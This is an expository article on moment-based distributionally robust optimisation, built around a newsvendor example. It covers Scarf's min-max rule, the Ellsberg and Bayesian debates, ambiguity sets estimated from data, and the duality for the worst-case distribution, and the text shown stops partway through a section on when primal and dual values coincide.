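# Moment-Based Distributionally Robust Optimisation and Worst-Case Distributions

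## Deciding when only a few facts about a distribution are known

Moment-based distributionally robust optimisation is a method for making decisions when the decision-maker knows a few facts about an uncertain quantity, such as its average and range, but not its full probability distribution. The decision-maker considers every distribution that agrees with those facts, finds the worst average result each available decision could have, and chooses the decision for which that result is best. The economist Herbert Scarf solved the first problem of this kind, an inventory problem, in 1958. Researchers in operations, finance, economics and machine learning have since adopted the approach.

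### The newsvendor problem

Scarf worked on what operations researchers now call the newsvendor problem. A seller must buy stock before knowing demand. Each unit costs c and sells for p, and unsold units are worthless afterwards, like yesterday's newspapers. If the seller orders q units and demand turns out to be d, the profit is

$$p\,\min(q,d) - cq.$$

*Newsvendor under Ambiguity and Misspecification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists applications of the newsvendor model in inventory, revenue management, capacity planning and healthcare.

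A seller who knows the distribution of demand can easily find the best order. One more unit costs c and brings in p only if demand exceeds the current order, so expected profit rises with each added unit as long as p times the probability of selling it is larger than c. The best order is therefore the quantile of demand at the critical ratio, 1 − c/p, which means that demand stays at or below the order with that probability.

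Take a seller with the following figures.

| Fact | Value |
|---|---|
| Price | 10 |
| Unit cost | 4 |
| Critical ratio | 1 − 4/10 = 0.6 |
| Mean demand | 100 |
| Lowest and highest possible demand | 40 and 200 |
| Standard deviation of demand | 30 |
| Mean absolute deviation (expected distance from the mean) | 24 |

If demand were normally distributed (a bell curve) with this mean and standard deviation, the seller would order the 60% point of that distribution, about 108 units. But normality is not among the facts in the table, and the seller may have no good way to establish it. A new product has no sales history. Even an old product's sales records can mislead, because they leave out customers who came after the stock had run out. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) analyses this difficulty for the same problem.

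### Ambiguity sets and guarantees

Very different distributions can fit the facts the seller knows. Suppose demand is 85 on an ordinary day, with probability 0.8, and 160 in a rush, with probability 0.2. The mean is 100, the standard deviation 30 and the mean absolute deviation 24. All three figures are the same if demand is instead 115 on an ordinary day, with probability 0.8, and 40 in a slump, with probability 0.2. Yet the critical-ratio rule gives an order of 85 for the rush distribution and 115 for the slump distribution, and a seller who assumes the wrong one earns less profit on average.

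| Order | Expected profit, rush distribution | Expected profit, slump distribution | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 510 | 420 | 420 |
| 100 | 480 | 480 | 480 |
| 115 | 450 | 540 | 450 |

Some vocabulary makes the general problem easy to write. The *support* is the set of values that the uncertain quantity can take, here the interval from 40 to 200. A *moment* is the expected value of some given function of the quantity. The mean is the moment of demand itself, the mean absolute deviation is the moment of the distance from 100, and a standard deviation of 30 around a mean of 100 amounts to saying that the expected square of demand is 10,900. The *ambiguity set* contains every distribution that has the stated support and moments. Write it as 𝒫, write Z for the uncertain quantity, and let ℓ(x, Z) be the loss from decision x, which for the seller is profit with its sign reversed.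 The expected loss is the average of ℓ(x, Z) under one distribution P, and the *worst-case expectation* of x is the largest expected loss over the whole ambiguity set. The method looks for the decision that makes this number smallest:

$$\min_{x \in X}\ \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(x,Z)].$$

If no distribution attains the maximum, the least upper bound takes its place. In terms of profit, a decision's *guarantee* is the highest level that its expected profit meets or exceeds under every distribution in the set, and the *robust decision* is the one with the highest guarantee.

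If the seller uses all the facts, the robust decision is to order 100 units. Since mean demand is 100, the average amount by which demand exceeds 100 must equal the average amount by which it falls short. These two averages add up to the mean absolute deviation of 24, so each is 12. A seller who orders 100 units therefore sells 88 on average and earns an average of 880 − 400 = 480, whichever distribution in the set is true. No other order guarantees as much, because a smaller one gives an average profit below 480 under the slump distribution and a larger one does so under the rush distribution. With fewer facts, the ambiguity set is larger, so the guarantee can only stay the same or fall, and the best order may change.

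### Who moves first

In the formula, the decision-maker first commits to x. An imagined adversary, who can see x, then picks the distribution in 𝒫 with the largest expected loss, and chance draws the actual demand from it. The adversary's choice therefore depends on the quantity ordered. The rush distribution above causes a larger expected loss than the slump distribution for an order of 115, and the reverse holds for an order of 85. The adversary must pick a distribution with the known moments, so it cannot make demand always 40. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) calls the inner maximisation "nature's subproblem" and treats it as the method's distinctive feature. It is also the hard part, because it is a search over infinitely many distributions.

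A decision-maker who moved second would know the distribution and so could do no worse than one who moved first, but often they would do no better. Suppose the adversary moves first and mixes the two distributions, with weight 2/3 on the rush and 1/3 on the slump. The mixture has the same mean, standard deviation and mean absolute deviation, so it belongs to the ambiguity set. Under it, every order from 85 to 115 earns 480, and every other order earns less. The seller therefore gets 480 regardless of who moves first. Under fairly mild conditions, the order of moves also makes no difference whenever the loss is convex in the decision.

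### Between stochastic programming and robust optimisation

The crudest way to handle uncertainty is to replace the uncertain quantity with its average. If average demand is 100 units, a seller who plans for exactly that demand orders 100 units and expects a profit of 600, but the true expected profit is 480. The order happens to be right in this case, but the profit forecast is 25% too high.

Stochastic programming, which Beale and Dantzig introduced independently in 1955, minimises the expected loss under one known distribution. Kuhn and colleagues identify two weaknesses in this approach. First, decision-makers seldom know the distribution, and a decision tuned closely to a wrong one can perform badly. Second, computing the expected loss of even a single decision can be very hard when there are many uncertain quantities.

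Robust optimisation, which Soyster proposed in 1973, does away with probabilities. The decision-maker states only which values are possible and minimises the largest loss over them. This is what the moment-based method becomes when the support is the only fact. An expected loss is an average of losses, so it cannot exceed the largest loss on the support. And the ambiguity set now includes the distributions that put all their weight on a single value, one of which sits at the worst value and attains that largest loss. Hence

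$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(x,Z)] = \max_{z}\ \ell(x,z),$$

where z runs over the support. For the seller the worst demand is always 40, the best order is 40 units and the guarantee is 240. The mean and the mean absolute deviation raise it to 480, which gives some idea of what two numbers can be worth.

Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe two older methods, stochastic programming and robust optimisation, as extreme cases of distributionally robust optimisation. The problem reduces to stochastic programming when the ambiguity set contains only the true distribution, and to robust optimisation when the set contains every distribution on the support. They trace the name "distributionally robust optimisation" to a 2010 paper by Delage and Ye, though the idea is much older.

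Earlier inventory theory, including *Optimal Inventory Policy* by Kenneth Arrow, Theodore Harris and Jacob Marschak (1951), took the probability distribution of demand as known. Scarf introduced the idea of deciding without that assumption in *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem* (1958), because future demand may follow a different distribution from past demand, in ways that nobody can predict. Scarf's seller knows only the mean and variance of demand, and chooses the order that maximises the smallest expected profit over all distributions with that mean and variance. Scarf showed that the worst of these distributions puts all its probability on two points, which leads to a short formula for the best order.

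### The case for the worst-case rule

The oldest argument for judging a decision by its worst expectation comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, who took the minimax rule from the theory of two-player games and applied it to uncertainty without an opponent. Wald's maximin rule ranks decisions by their worst outcome. Applied directly to demand, it is very cautious and leads the seller to order 40 units. In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz considered a decision-maker who knows that the true distribution lies in some set, and proposed scoring each action by a weighted combination of its best and worst expected payoffs over that set. With all the weight on the worst, this is the rule Scarf used.

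Neither proposal explains why a reasonable person would want to be so careful, but *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) gave evidence that many people do. In its example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather win 100 on red than on black. Most would also rather win 100 on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, since the first requires red to be more likely than black and the second requires the reverse.

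The worst-case rule accounts for both preferences. The urn is a small moment problem, because the probability of red is the expected value of a function equal to 1 on red and 0 otherwise. That moment is 1/3, while the probability of black can lie anywhere from 0 to 2/3. A bet on red is worth 33 in expectation, and a bet on black is worth 0 in the worst case. A bet on "black or yellow" has an expected value of 67 whatever the mix of black and yellow, while "red or yellow" is worth 33 in the worst case. This evidence for the rule is only suggestive. Ellsberg first asked fellow theorists about hypothetical bets, although later laboratory experiments found the same pattern. Some people preferred the unknown odds, and Ellsberg thought them no less reasonable.

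The formal foundation dates from 1989, when Gilboa and Schmeidler published *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*. They start from a person's preferences between acts, meaning options whose results depend on an unknown state of the world, and impose conditions on those preferences. Several are standard, such as transitivity and continuity. Two carry the argument:

- *Certainty-independence.* If a person prefers f to g, the preference survives when both are mixed in the same proportion with the same sure result. Classical expected utility theory requires this for mixtures with any act at all, sure or not.
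- *Uncertainty aversion.* If a person is indifferent between f and g, a mixture of the two is at least as good as either. In Ellsberg's urn, a bet on black and a bet on yellow are equally attractive. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives a 1/3 chance of winning whatever the urn contains, and the condition lets a person value that hedge.

Preferences meet all the conditions exactly when there exist a utility function and a closed, convex set of probability distributions such that the person always prefers the act with the higher minimum expected utility over the set. This theorem supports the rule but does not fully justify Scarf's use of it, because the set in the theorem comes from the person's preferences. Scarf's use further assumes that this set consists of all the distributions with the measured mean and variance, and a decision-maker who finds some of those distributions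 absurd can reasonably leave them out.

### The Bayesian objection

The main rival to the worst-case approach comes from Leonard Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which showed that anyone whose choices satisfy seven postulates acts as though maximising expected utility under a single probability distribution. On this view, a coherent seller has one prior, a distribution that expresses the seller's beliefs, and orders the quantity at its 60th percentile. A seller who doesn't know the true distribution should still have a prior, because a prior expresses that kind of uncertainty.

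Howard Raiffa sharpened the point in 1961 by adding a coin toss. Someone who makes Ellsberg's two choices is offered two packages. The first is a bet on red if the coin lands heads and on "black or yellow" if it lands tails. The second is a bet on black if the coin lands heads and on "red or yellow" if it lands tails. The person prefers the first package however the coin lands, but both packages win with probability exactly one half for every possible mix of balls. A follower of the worst-case rule therefore has to accept being indifferent between the packages before the toss while preferring the first after either result. Ellsberg replied that the coin changes the problem, and it does, because it adds a hedge that the original bets lacked, but this result is still awkward to accept.

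A Bayesian seller also needs a way to choose a prior. In *A maximum entropy approach to the newsvendor problem with partial information*, Andersson, Jörnsten and colleagues (2013) use the distribution with the greatest entropy among those with the known mean and variance, which is roughly the one that adds least to those facts. They compare the resulting order with those from Scarf's rule and minimax regret, another cautious criterion. If demand could take any value on the real line, this distribution would be normal and the order would be 108 units. If demand is normal, 108 units earn about 484 and the robust order of 100 earns about 480. The 108 units earn 464 under the rush distribution and 512 under the slump distribution. Compared with ordering 108 units, the robust order earns slightly less if demand is normal and more in a rush, but falls further behind in a slump.

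The best reply to the Bayesian is that a prior adds something to the facts, just as the robust seller's caution does. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* separates two standards. One act is objectively better than another if its expected utility is at least as high under every prior in the set, and subjectively better if its minimum expected utility is at least as high. The seller's facts are enough to rule out many orders by the objective standard. An order of q can never earn more than 6q, nor more than 1,000 − 4q on average, so 100 units beat every order below 80 or above 130 under every distribution in the set. The facts are not enough to choose between 85, 100 and 115, so any rule that does must also rely on something else, such as a prior or caution.

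The two approaches also differ less in practice than in principle. The seller's robust order of 100 is a best order under the earlier 2/3 to 1/3 mixture, so a Bayesian with that prior could place it too. The Bayesian can fairly answer that nobody believes in the mixture, whose weights would change with the price. For Scarf's problem, *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor* (Das, Dhara and Natarajan, 2018) describes a single distribution for which the robust order is best at every price and cost. It is a version of Student's t distribution with infinite variance, so a Bayesian who held it as a prior would contradict the finite variance that Scarf's seller started from. Scarf does not seem to have regarded the two approaches as opposed, and published *Bayes Solutions of the Statistical Inventory Problem* in 1959, a year after the min-max paper.

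Both sides of this dispute assume that the mean and variance are correct, which may be the less reliable assumption. Liu and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where the true distribution lies somewhere in the set, from misspecification, where it lies outside because the stated facts are wrong. Using a year of daily demand data for a drinking-water product, they computed a 95% confidence interval for each month's mean from the previous month's data. The interval contained the actual mean in 2 of 11 months.

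## Choosing the constraints and estimating them from data

Each extra fact may raise the guarantee, but it adds a number that may be wrong. The seller therefore has to pick facts that the evidence supports, check that some distribution satisfies all of them, and leave a margin for error.

### Which facts to impose

The support usually comes from knowledge of the situation, such as the number of seats on a plane. Past data are a poor substitute because the highest value in a sample is usually below the true maximum. If demand on different days is independent and follows one continuous distribution, demand on the 26th day has a 1/26 chance, or about 4%, of exceeding demand on every one of the first 25. A support that is too wide costs the seller some profit, while one that is too narrow can make the guarantee false.

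The mean is the easiest moment to estimate, and experts can often suggest a value when data are scarce. According to *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification on moment class using Canonical Moments* (2018), analysts in nuclear safety often know only the mean or variance of an uncertain input.

The seller can describe the spread with the variance or the mean absolute deviation, which differ in their sensitivity to outliers. Suppose the seller has 25 records, spread symmetrically around 100, and a typing error changes one of them from 100 to 200.

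| Average over the 25 records | Correct data | With the error |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | 100 | 104 |
| Distance from 100 | 24 | 28 |
| Squared distance from 100 | 900 | 1,300 |
| Cubed distance from 100 | 0 | 40,000 |

The error raises the average distance by 17% and the average squared distance by 44%. It also makes symmetric data look skewed.

The choice of constraints affects how hard the optimisation is. The graph of the absolute distance consists of two straight lines, so constraints on it often lead to linear programmes, which computers solve very quickly. Constraints on variances and covariances lead to semidefinite programmes, convex problems in which a matrix of variables must have no negative eigenvalue. Standard software solves these too, but more slowly. Constraints on higher moments generally make the problem NP-hard, as Kuhn and colleagues note, so no efficient method is known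 for solving every case. Nie, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Moment Ambiguity Sets*, approach such problems through semidefinite approximations that converge to the right answer under certain assumptions.

Covariances are useful when a decision involves many quantities that move together, but there are many to estimate. A shop with 100 products has 5,050 variances and covariances. If it has only 25 observations of each product, the estimated covariance matrix will be singular, meaning that some combinations of products appear to have no risk. The 100 mean absolute deviations are easier to estimate but contain no information about how the products move together.

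An upper limit on the spread is often enough. Kuhn and colleagues describe a technique from Wiesemann, Kuhn and Sim that simplifies such limits. It adds a second uncertain quantity U, which has a mean of 24 and is always at least as large as the distance between demand Z and 100. The mean absolute deviation of demand then cannot exceed 24. The constraints specify only the support and mean of the pair (Z, U), so any method for known means also handles this problem.

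How useful a constraint is depends on the decision. *On a Class of Uncertainty Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Delage, 2011) considers problems in which the profit is convex in the uncertain quantities, so more spread raises the expected profit. This applies to an airline choosing its fleet, because it can reassign its planes once it knows prices and costs. If the ambiguity set puts only an upper limit on the spread, the worst distribution puts all its weight on the mean, and the airline can plan with means alone. Delage tried this on three test cases. In the largest, with 13 types of aircraft and 535 flights, planning with means took 30 seconds, compared with 6 hours for a stochastic programme with 100 scenarios, and the airline could have gained at most 8% by knowing the full distribution. For the newsvendor, by contrast, more spread lowers the expected profit, so an upper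 limit on the spread is useful.

### Checking that some distribution fits the facts

If no distribution satisfies the stated facts, the ambiguity set is empty and the problem has no meaning. This can easily happen when figures come from different records. For a quantity on an interval from a to b with mean μ, two limits on the spread are easy to check. The product (b − Z)(Z − a) is never negative, so its expected value is not negative either, and multiplying out gives

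$$\operatorname{Var}(Z) \le (b-\mu)(\mu-a).$$

For the seller, the variance can be at most 100 × 60 = 6,000, a standard deviation of about 77. The variance reaches this limit when demand is 40 with probability 0.625 and 200 with probability 0.375. Mixing this distribution with a constant demand of 100 can produce any smaller variance.

The same two-point distribution has the largest mean absolute deviation. The distance from the mean is a convex function, so on the interval it never rises above the straight line that joins its values at a and b. Taking expected values gives

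$$\mathbb{E}|Z-\mu| \le \frac{2(\mu-a)(b-\mu)}{b-a},$$

which is 75 for the seller.

Facts that pass these tests separately may still conflict. With a mean absolute deviation of 24, the average excess over 100 and the average shortfall are both 12. No excess is larger than 100 and no shortfall larger than 60, so the variance is at most 12 × 100 + 12 × 60 = 1,920. It is also at least 24² = 576, because a standard deviation is never smaller than the mean absolute deviation. A mean absolute deviation of 24 and a standard deviation of 50 would pass both earlier tests, yet no distribution on the interval has both. The seller's actual variance of 900 is within the limits, and the rush distribution shows that all the facts can hold together.

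With several quantities, let M be the matrix whose (i, j) entry is the expected value of ZᵢZⱼ. Subtracting μμᵀ from M gives the covariance matrix, which must be positive semidefinite, with no negative eigenvalues, because otherwise some weighted sum of the quantities would have a negative variance. Suppose demand for each of three products has a standard deviation of 30, and someone estimates each pairwise correlation as −0.6, using different months for each pair. Each correlation is plausible on its own, but together they would give total demand a variance of 3 × 900 − 6 × 540 = −540. If the quantities can take any real values, every μ and M that meet this condition are possible, since a normal distribution with those moments exists. A bounded support adds further restrictions.

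Higher moments of a single quantity call for a test with Hankel matrices, in which every diagonal running from lower left to upper right holds a single repeated value. Write mₖ for the expected value of Zᵏ. For four moments the matrix is

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&m_1&m_2\\ m_1&m_2&m_3\\ m_2&m_3&m_4\end{pmatrix}.$$

For any numbers c₀, c₁ and c₂, the expected value of (c₀ + c₁Z + c₂Z²)² equals cᵀHc. A square cannot have a negative expected value, so H must be positive semidefinite. If all the eigenvalues of H are positive, a distribution with these moments exists on the whole real line.

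On an interval, one builds similar matrices after multiplying by functions that are never negative there. For three moments, Z − a and b − Z give

$$\begin{pmatrix} m_1-a & m_2-am_1\\ m_2-am_1 & m_3-am_2\end{pmatrix}
\quad\text{and}\quad
\begin{pmatrix} b-m_1 & bm_1-m_2\\ bm_1-m_2 & bm_2-m_3\end{pmatrix}.$$

A distribution on the interval has these moments exactly when both matrices are positive semidefinite. Given the seller's range, mean and variance, this condition puts the third moment between 1,229,500 and 1,351,900, and the expected cubed distance from the mean between −40,500 and 81,900. Only the slump distribution has the lowest possible third moment, so a seller who knew that the third moment was this low would know the whole distribution. Third moments are hard to estimate, though. The single typing error above shifted the cubed distance by 40,000, a third of the possible range.

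### Allowing for estimation error

Suppose the seller's mean of 100 comes from 25 observations with a standard deviation of 30. The standard error of the mean is 30/√25 = 6, and a margin of two standard errors gives an approximate 95% confidence interval from 88 to 112.

*Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* explains that such intervals, which rely on Student's t-statistic, are only approximate unless the data are normal. A common rule of thumb is to use more than 30 observations. If demand follows the rush distribution, a 95% interval from 25 observations contains the true mean only about 90% of the time, mostly because some samples include too few rushes. A bound that holds for every distribution on the support is much wider. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of demand, gives a margin of about 43 units instead of 12, and the seller would need 328 observations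 to reduce it to 12.

Even with the narrower margin, which allows any mean from 88 to 112, the robust order drops from 100 to 88 if the other facts stay the same. In the worst case the mean is 88 and average sales are 76, so the seller earns 760 − 352 = 408. The guarantee was 480 when the seller treated the mean as exact.

El Ghaoui, Oks and Oustry introduced ambiguity sets with uncertain moments in 2003. Their set, as Kuhn and colleagues present it, puts lower and upper bounds on the mean and on the second-moment matrix:

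$$\underline{\mu}\le \mathbb{E}[Z]\le\overline{\mu},\qquad \underline{M}\preceq \mathbb{E}[ZZ^{\mathsf T}]\preceq\overline{M}.$$

Here A ⪯ B means that B − A is positive semidefinite. For a single quantity, this reduces to A ≤ B. The resulting set is the union of the mean-and-variance sets for all pairs of moments within the bounds.

Bounding the mean and the expected square separately can admit distributions that the seller has reason to reject. If demand has a standard deviation of 30 and a mean between 88 and 112, its expected square lies between 8,644 and 13,444. But these two intervals also allow a mean of 88 with an expected square of 13,000, which implies a standard deviation above 72.

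### The Delage and Ye set

Delage and Ye (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Under Moment Uncertainty with Application to Data-Driven Problems*, avoid this problem by measuring the spread around the estimated mean. Their set contains all distributions on the support that satisfy

$$(\mathbb{E}[Z]-\hat\mu)^{\mathsf T}\hat\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbb{E}[Z]-\hat\mu)\le\gamma_1,$$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Z-\hat\mu)(Z-\hat\mu)^{\mathsf T}\big]\preceq\gamma_2\hat\Sigma,$$

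where μ̂ and Σ̂ are the estimated mean and covariance matrix. The size parameter γ₁ limits the error in the mean, relative to the estimated spread. With one product, γ₁ = 0.16 allows the mean to differ from 100 by 0.4 standard deviations, which gives the interval from 88 to 112. The other size parameter, γ₂, limits the spread. If it is 1.3, the expected squared distance from 100 is at most 1,170, so a distribution with mean 88 can have a variance of at most 1,170 − 144 = 1,026.

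The set is nonempty if the estimated mean lies in the support, because the distribution that puts all its probability on the estimated mean satisfies both conditions. For many losses, the robust decision can be found by solving a semidefinite programme.

To set the sizes from data, the decision-maker computes the sample mean and covariance matrix from N independent observations and chooses an acceptable probability δ that the true distribution lies outside the set. If a ball of radius R contains the support, Delage gives the required sizes as

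$$\gamma_1=O\!\left(\frac{R^2}{N}\log\frac1\delta\right),\qquad
\gamma_2-1=O\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\sqrt N}\sqrt{\log\frac1\delta}\right).$$

The O notation leaves out constant factors. Four times as much data cuts γ₁ to a quarter, which halves the margin for the mean, and also halves γ₂ − 1. Lowering δ from 5% to 1% raises γ₁ by about half. The support must be bounded because otherwise an enormous but very rare value could change the moments without appearing in the sample.

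With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, the set contains the true distribution. When it does, the guarantees for all decisions hold at once, so the decision-maker can look at the data, compare thousands of decisions and choose the best without weakening the guarantee. This result requires the observations to be independent draws from the distribution that will also govern the future. That assumption can fail badly, as in the drinking-water sales that Liu and colleagues examined, where one month's data were a poor guide to the next month's mean.

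Machine learning researchers had faced the same problem earlier. Shawe-Taylor and Cristianini (2003), in *Estimating the Moments of a Random Vector with Applications*, bounded the error of sample moments. Cousins and Shawe-Taylor, in *High-Probability Minimax Probability Machines*, found signs that allowing for this error improves predictions when data are limited.

In practice, users often choose the sizes by judgement. *Distributionally Robust Portfolio under Moment Uncertainty*, an example in the guide to the Python package RSOME, estimates the moments of eight stocks from 250 daily returns and sets γ₁ to 0.25 and γ₂ to 1.5. If the sample mean were normally distributed, a 95% confidence region would need a γ₁ of only about 0.06. A γ₁ of 0.25 allows an error in any one stock's mean return of up to half its daily standard deviation, which is large for a daily mean.

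Delage and Ye tested their set on portfolio choice, using prices of 30 stocks from 1992 to 2007. Delage's account compares two investors over 300 runs, in the periods 2001–2004 and 2004–2007. One used the moment set, while the other treated the past sample as the true distribution. The robust investor did better 79% of the time, with an average improvement of 67%. This is good evidence against trusting the sample completely. But the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from allowing for errors in the moments, because neither investor applied the worst-case rule while treating the estimated moments as exact.

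### Gelbrich sets

A more recent way to draw the set starts from a distance between pairs of moments. The Gelbrich distance between a mean and covariance matrix (μ, Σ) and their estimates (μ̂, Σ̂) is

$$G=\sqrt{\|\mu-\hat\mu\|^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma+\hat\Sigma-2\big(\hat\Sigma^{1/2}\Sigma\hat\Sigma^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\right)},$$

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The Gelbrich set contains every distribution whose moments lie within a chosen radius r of the estimates. Nguyen, Shafiee, Filipović and Kuhn introduced it in 2021 for portfolio choice.

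For a single quantity the formula reduces to the ordinary distance between two points in a plane:

$$G=\sqrt{(\mu-\hat\mu)^2+(\sigma-\hat\sigma)^2}.$$

If the seller sets r to 12, the mean can be as low as 88 with the standard deviation at 30, or the standard deviation can be as high as 42 with the mean at 100. A mean of 88 with a standard deviation of 42 is outside the set, although separate intervals for the mean and standard deviation would allow it. The set also limits the standard deviation from below, which the Delage and Ye set does not. But the Gelbrich distance depends on the units, so a product that sells in thousands will dominate the distance over one that sells in tens unless the seller rescales the data. Delage and Ye's condition on the mean already adjusts for scale.

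Kuhn and colleagues show that the Gelbrich set is convex, which makes the optimisation much easier. Convexity is not obvious, because a mixture's variance can exceed the average variance of its components. For example, an equal mixture of two distributions with means 88 and 112 and standard deviation 30 has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 32. This mixture is well inside the radius of 12, and they prove that no mixture of distributions in the set falls outside it. The squared distance can be computed by solving a semidefinite programme, which standard software can handle.

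### Moments that depend on the decision

So far the seller's decision has not affected demand, but setting a price usually does. Suppose that raising the price from 10 to 11 reduces mean demand from 100 to 92 and leaves the mean absolute deviation at 24. A seller who overlooks this will order 100 units and expect 11 × 88 − 400 = 568. If demand is now 77 with probability 0.8 and 152 with probability 0.2, the seller earns about 498 on average. Ordering 92 units would have guaranteed 11 × 80 − 368 = 512, which is more than the 480 at the old price.

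Rahimian and Mehrotra (2026), in *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity*, study sellers who set prices and stock levels for several products at once. Their ambiguity set contains distributions on a fixed list of demand scenarios. The nominal mean and variance depend on all the prices, because a product loses customers to its substitutes when it becomes more expensive. The true mean must lie within a chosen percentage of the nominal mean, and the expected square of demand must lie between chosen multiples of its nominal value. A second application concerns facilities whose locations affect how many customers come.

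Compared with a model whose moments stay fixed, the model with decision-dependent moments reduced the sellers' post-decision disappointment, the gap between the predicted cost and the cost that follows, by up to 65% on average. It reduced costs on new data by up to 11% for sellers and 7% for facilities. It takes longer to solve because the decision changes the ambiguity set and the problem is no longer convex. Medium and large newsvendor problems took between 2 and 25 times as long. The gains depend on knowing how demand responds to the decision, which may be harder to estimate than a mean.

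### Combining several data sources

A seller with few records may be able to draw on other evidence, such as a supplier's figures or sales of a similar product. The seller can build an ambiguity set from each source and keep only the distributions that belong to all of them. Suppose the seller's own data give a range of 88 to 112 for the mean, and a trade association's figures give 97 to 125. Combining them narrows the range to 97 to 112, which raises the guarantee from 408 to 462. If each set excludes the true distribution with probability at most 5%, their intersection excludes it with probability at most 10%. If the association had instead reported a mean between 115 and 125, no distribution would belong to both sets, which would suggest that one source is wrong or describes different customers.

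Combining the sets is much harder when there are many uncertain quantities. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Şen, Selvi and colleagues, 2026) discusses sets that each contain all distributions within some distance of one source's data. Earlier in 2026, Rychener and co-authors showed that even deciding whether such sets overlap can be NP-hard. Known exact methods go through every combination of one record from each source, so three sources with 100 records each produce a million combinations.

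Şen and colleagues replace the single worst-case problem with a sum of separate problems, one for each source. Penalty functions, known as Lagrange multipliers, link these problems so that together they still describe one distribution. Finding the best penalty functions is as hard as the original problem, but restricting them to a simple linear form makes the calculation manageable and gives an upper limit on the worst-case loss. The resulting decision may be more cautious than necessary, but its guarantee still holds. The method works with different kinds of sets, including moment sets. In one experiment, training a classifier on both noisy moments and histograms, rather than only one of them, roughly halved its shortfall from the best possible result.

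## Finding the worst-case distribution by duality

After choosing an ambiguity set, the seller needs to find how large the average loss from a given order could be. Duality turns the search over infinitely many distributions into a search for a few numbers, one for each moment plus one more, and provides a short proof that the answer is correct.

### The adversary's problem

Fix the order, and write ℓ(z) for the loss when demand turns out to be z. If demand comes in whole units from 40 to 200, a distribution is a list of 161 probabilities, and the adversary chooses them to solve

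$$\max_{w\ge 0}\ \sum_z w_z\,\ell(z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_z w_z=1,\qquad \sum_z w_z f_i(z)=m_i\quad(i=1,\dots,n).$$

Each fᵢ is a moment function and mᵢ is its known expected value. A seller who knows the mean and the mean absolute deviation of demand has n = 2, with f₁(z) = z, m₁ = 100, f₂(z) = |z − 100| and m₂ = 24. The adversary's problem is a linear programme because the objective and the constraints are linear in the probabilities, even if the loss is nonlinear or discontinuous in demand.

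If demand can take any value in an interval, integrals replace the sums. Shapiro (2000), in *On duality theory of conic linear problems*, treats the unknown as a non-negative measure P, which spreads weight over the support as a distribution does but can have any total weight. A constraint then sets the total to 1:

$$\max_{P\ge 0}\ \int \ell\,dP\quad\text{subject to}\quad \int dP=1,\qquad \int f_i\,dP=m_i\quad(i=1,\dots,n).$$

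This is the primal moment problem.

### Deriving the dual problem

Suppose the adversary may break the constraints but pays for doing so, at a rate λ₀ for the total weight and λᵢ for the i-th moment. These rates, called multipliers, can be positive or negative. The adversary's payoff becomes

$$\int \ell\,dP+\lambda_0\Big(1-\int dP\Big)+\sum_i\lambda_i\Big(m_i-\int f_i\,dP\Big).$$

For a distribution in the ambiguity set the added terms are zero, so the payoff is still the expected loss. Collecting the terms that contain P gives

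$$\lambda_0+\sum_i\lambda_i m_i+\int\Big(\ell(z)-\lambda_0-\sum_i\lambda_i f_i(z)\Big)\,dP(z).$$

Now let the adversary choose any non-negative measure. If the bracket is positive at some z, the adversary can pile unlimited weight on that point and the payoff has no upper limit. If the bracket is never positive, the adversary can do no better than to choose no weight at all, which leaves λ₀ + Σλᵢmᵢ. The multipliers therefore give a finite upper limit exactly when λ₀ + Σλᵢfᵢ(z) is a majorant, a function that lies on or above the loss at every point of the support. The dual problem is to find the cheapest one:

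$$\min_{\lambda_0,\dots,\lambda_n}\ \lambda_0+\sum_i\lambda_i m_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lambda_0+\sum_i\lambda_i f_i(z)\ge \ell(z)\ \text{ for every } z \text{ in the support.}$$

It has only n + 1 unknowns, though it has a constraint for every possible demand.

The proof that a majorant's cost limits the expected loss takes two lines. For any distribution P in the ambiguity set and any majorant,

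$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(Z)]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_P\Big[\lambda_0+\sum_i\lambda_i f_i(Z)\Big]$$

$$=\ \lambda_0+\sum_i\lambda_i m_i.$$

The inequality holds because the majorant is never below the loss, and the equality holds because every distribution in the set has the same moments. This result, called weak duality, is useful even when the majorant with the lowest expected value is unknown, because any majorant gives a valid upper bound on the worst-case expected loss, though the bound may be looser than necessary.

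The seller's order of 100 units is an easy case. The smaller of 100 and z equals (100 + z − |z − 100|)/2, so the loss is exactly

$$400-10\min(100,z)=-100-5z+5|z-100|.$$

The loss is a combination of the moment functions, so it is its own majorant. Its cost is −100 − 500 + 120 = −480, the negative of the guaranteed profit of 480.

The multipliers also measure how much the guarantee changes when each moment changes. Here an extra unit of mean absolute deviation lowers the guarantee by 5. Shapiro shows that the multipliers give these rates of change whenever the dual problem has exactly one solution, which is true for almost every choice of moments with a finite worst-case expectation.

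If the moments themselves are uncertain, the majorant must be priced at the least favourable moments. For a set F of possible moment vectors, Kuhn and colleagues replace the cost by

$$\lambda_0+\max_{m\in F}\ \sum_i\lambda_i m_i.$$

The condition on the majorant stays the same, because it concerns the support and the loss rather than the moments.

### When the two values are equal

Weak duality allows the smallest expected value of any majorant to exceed the largest expected loss. To see when this can happen, suppose that the mean is the only known moment, and plot the loss against demand. Each distribution is a point on this plot, with its mean on the horizontal axis and its expected loss on the vertical axis. Together these points fill the convex hull of the graph, the smallest convex region that contains it.

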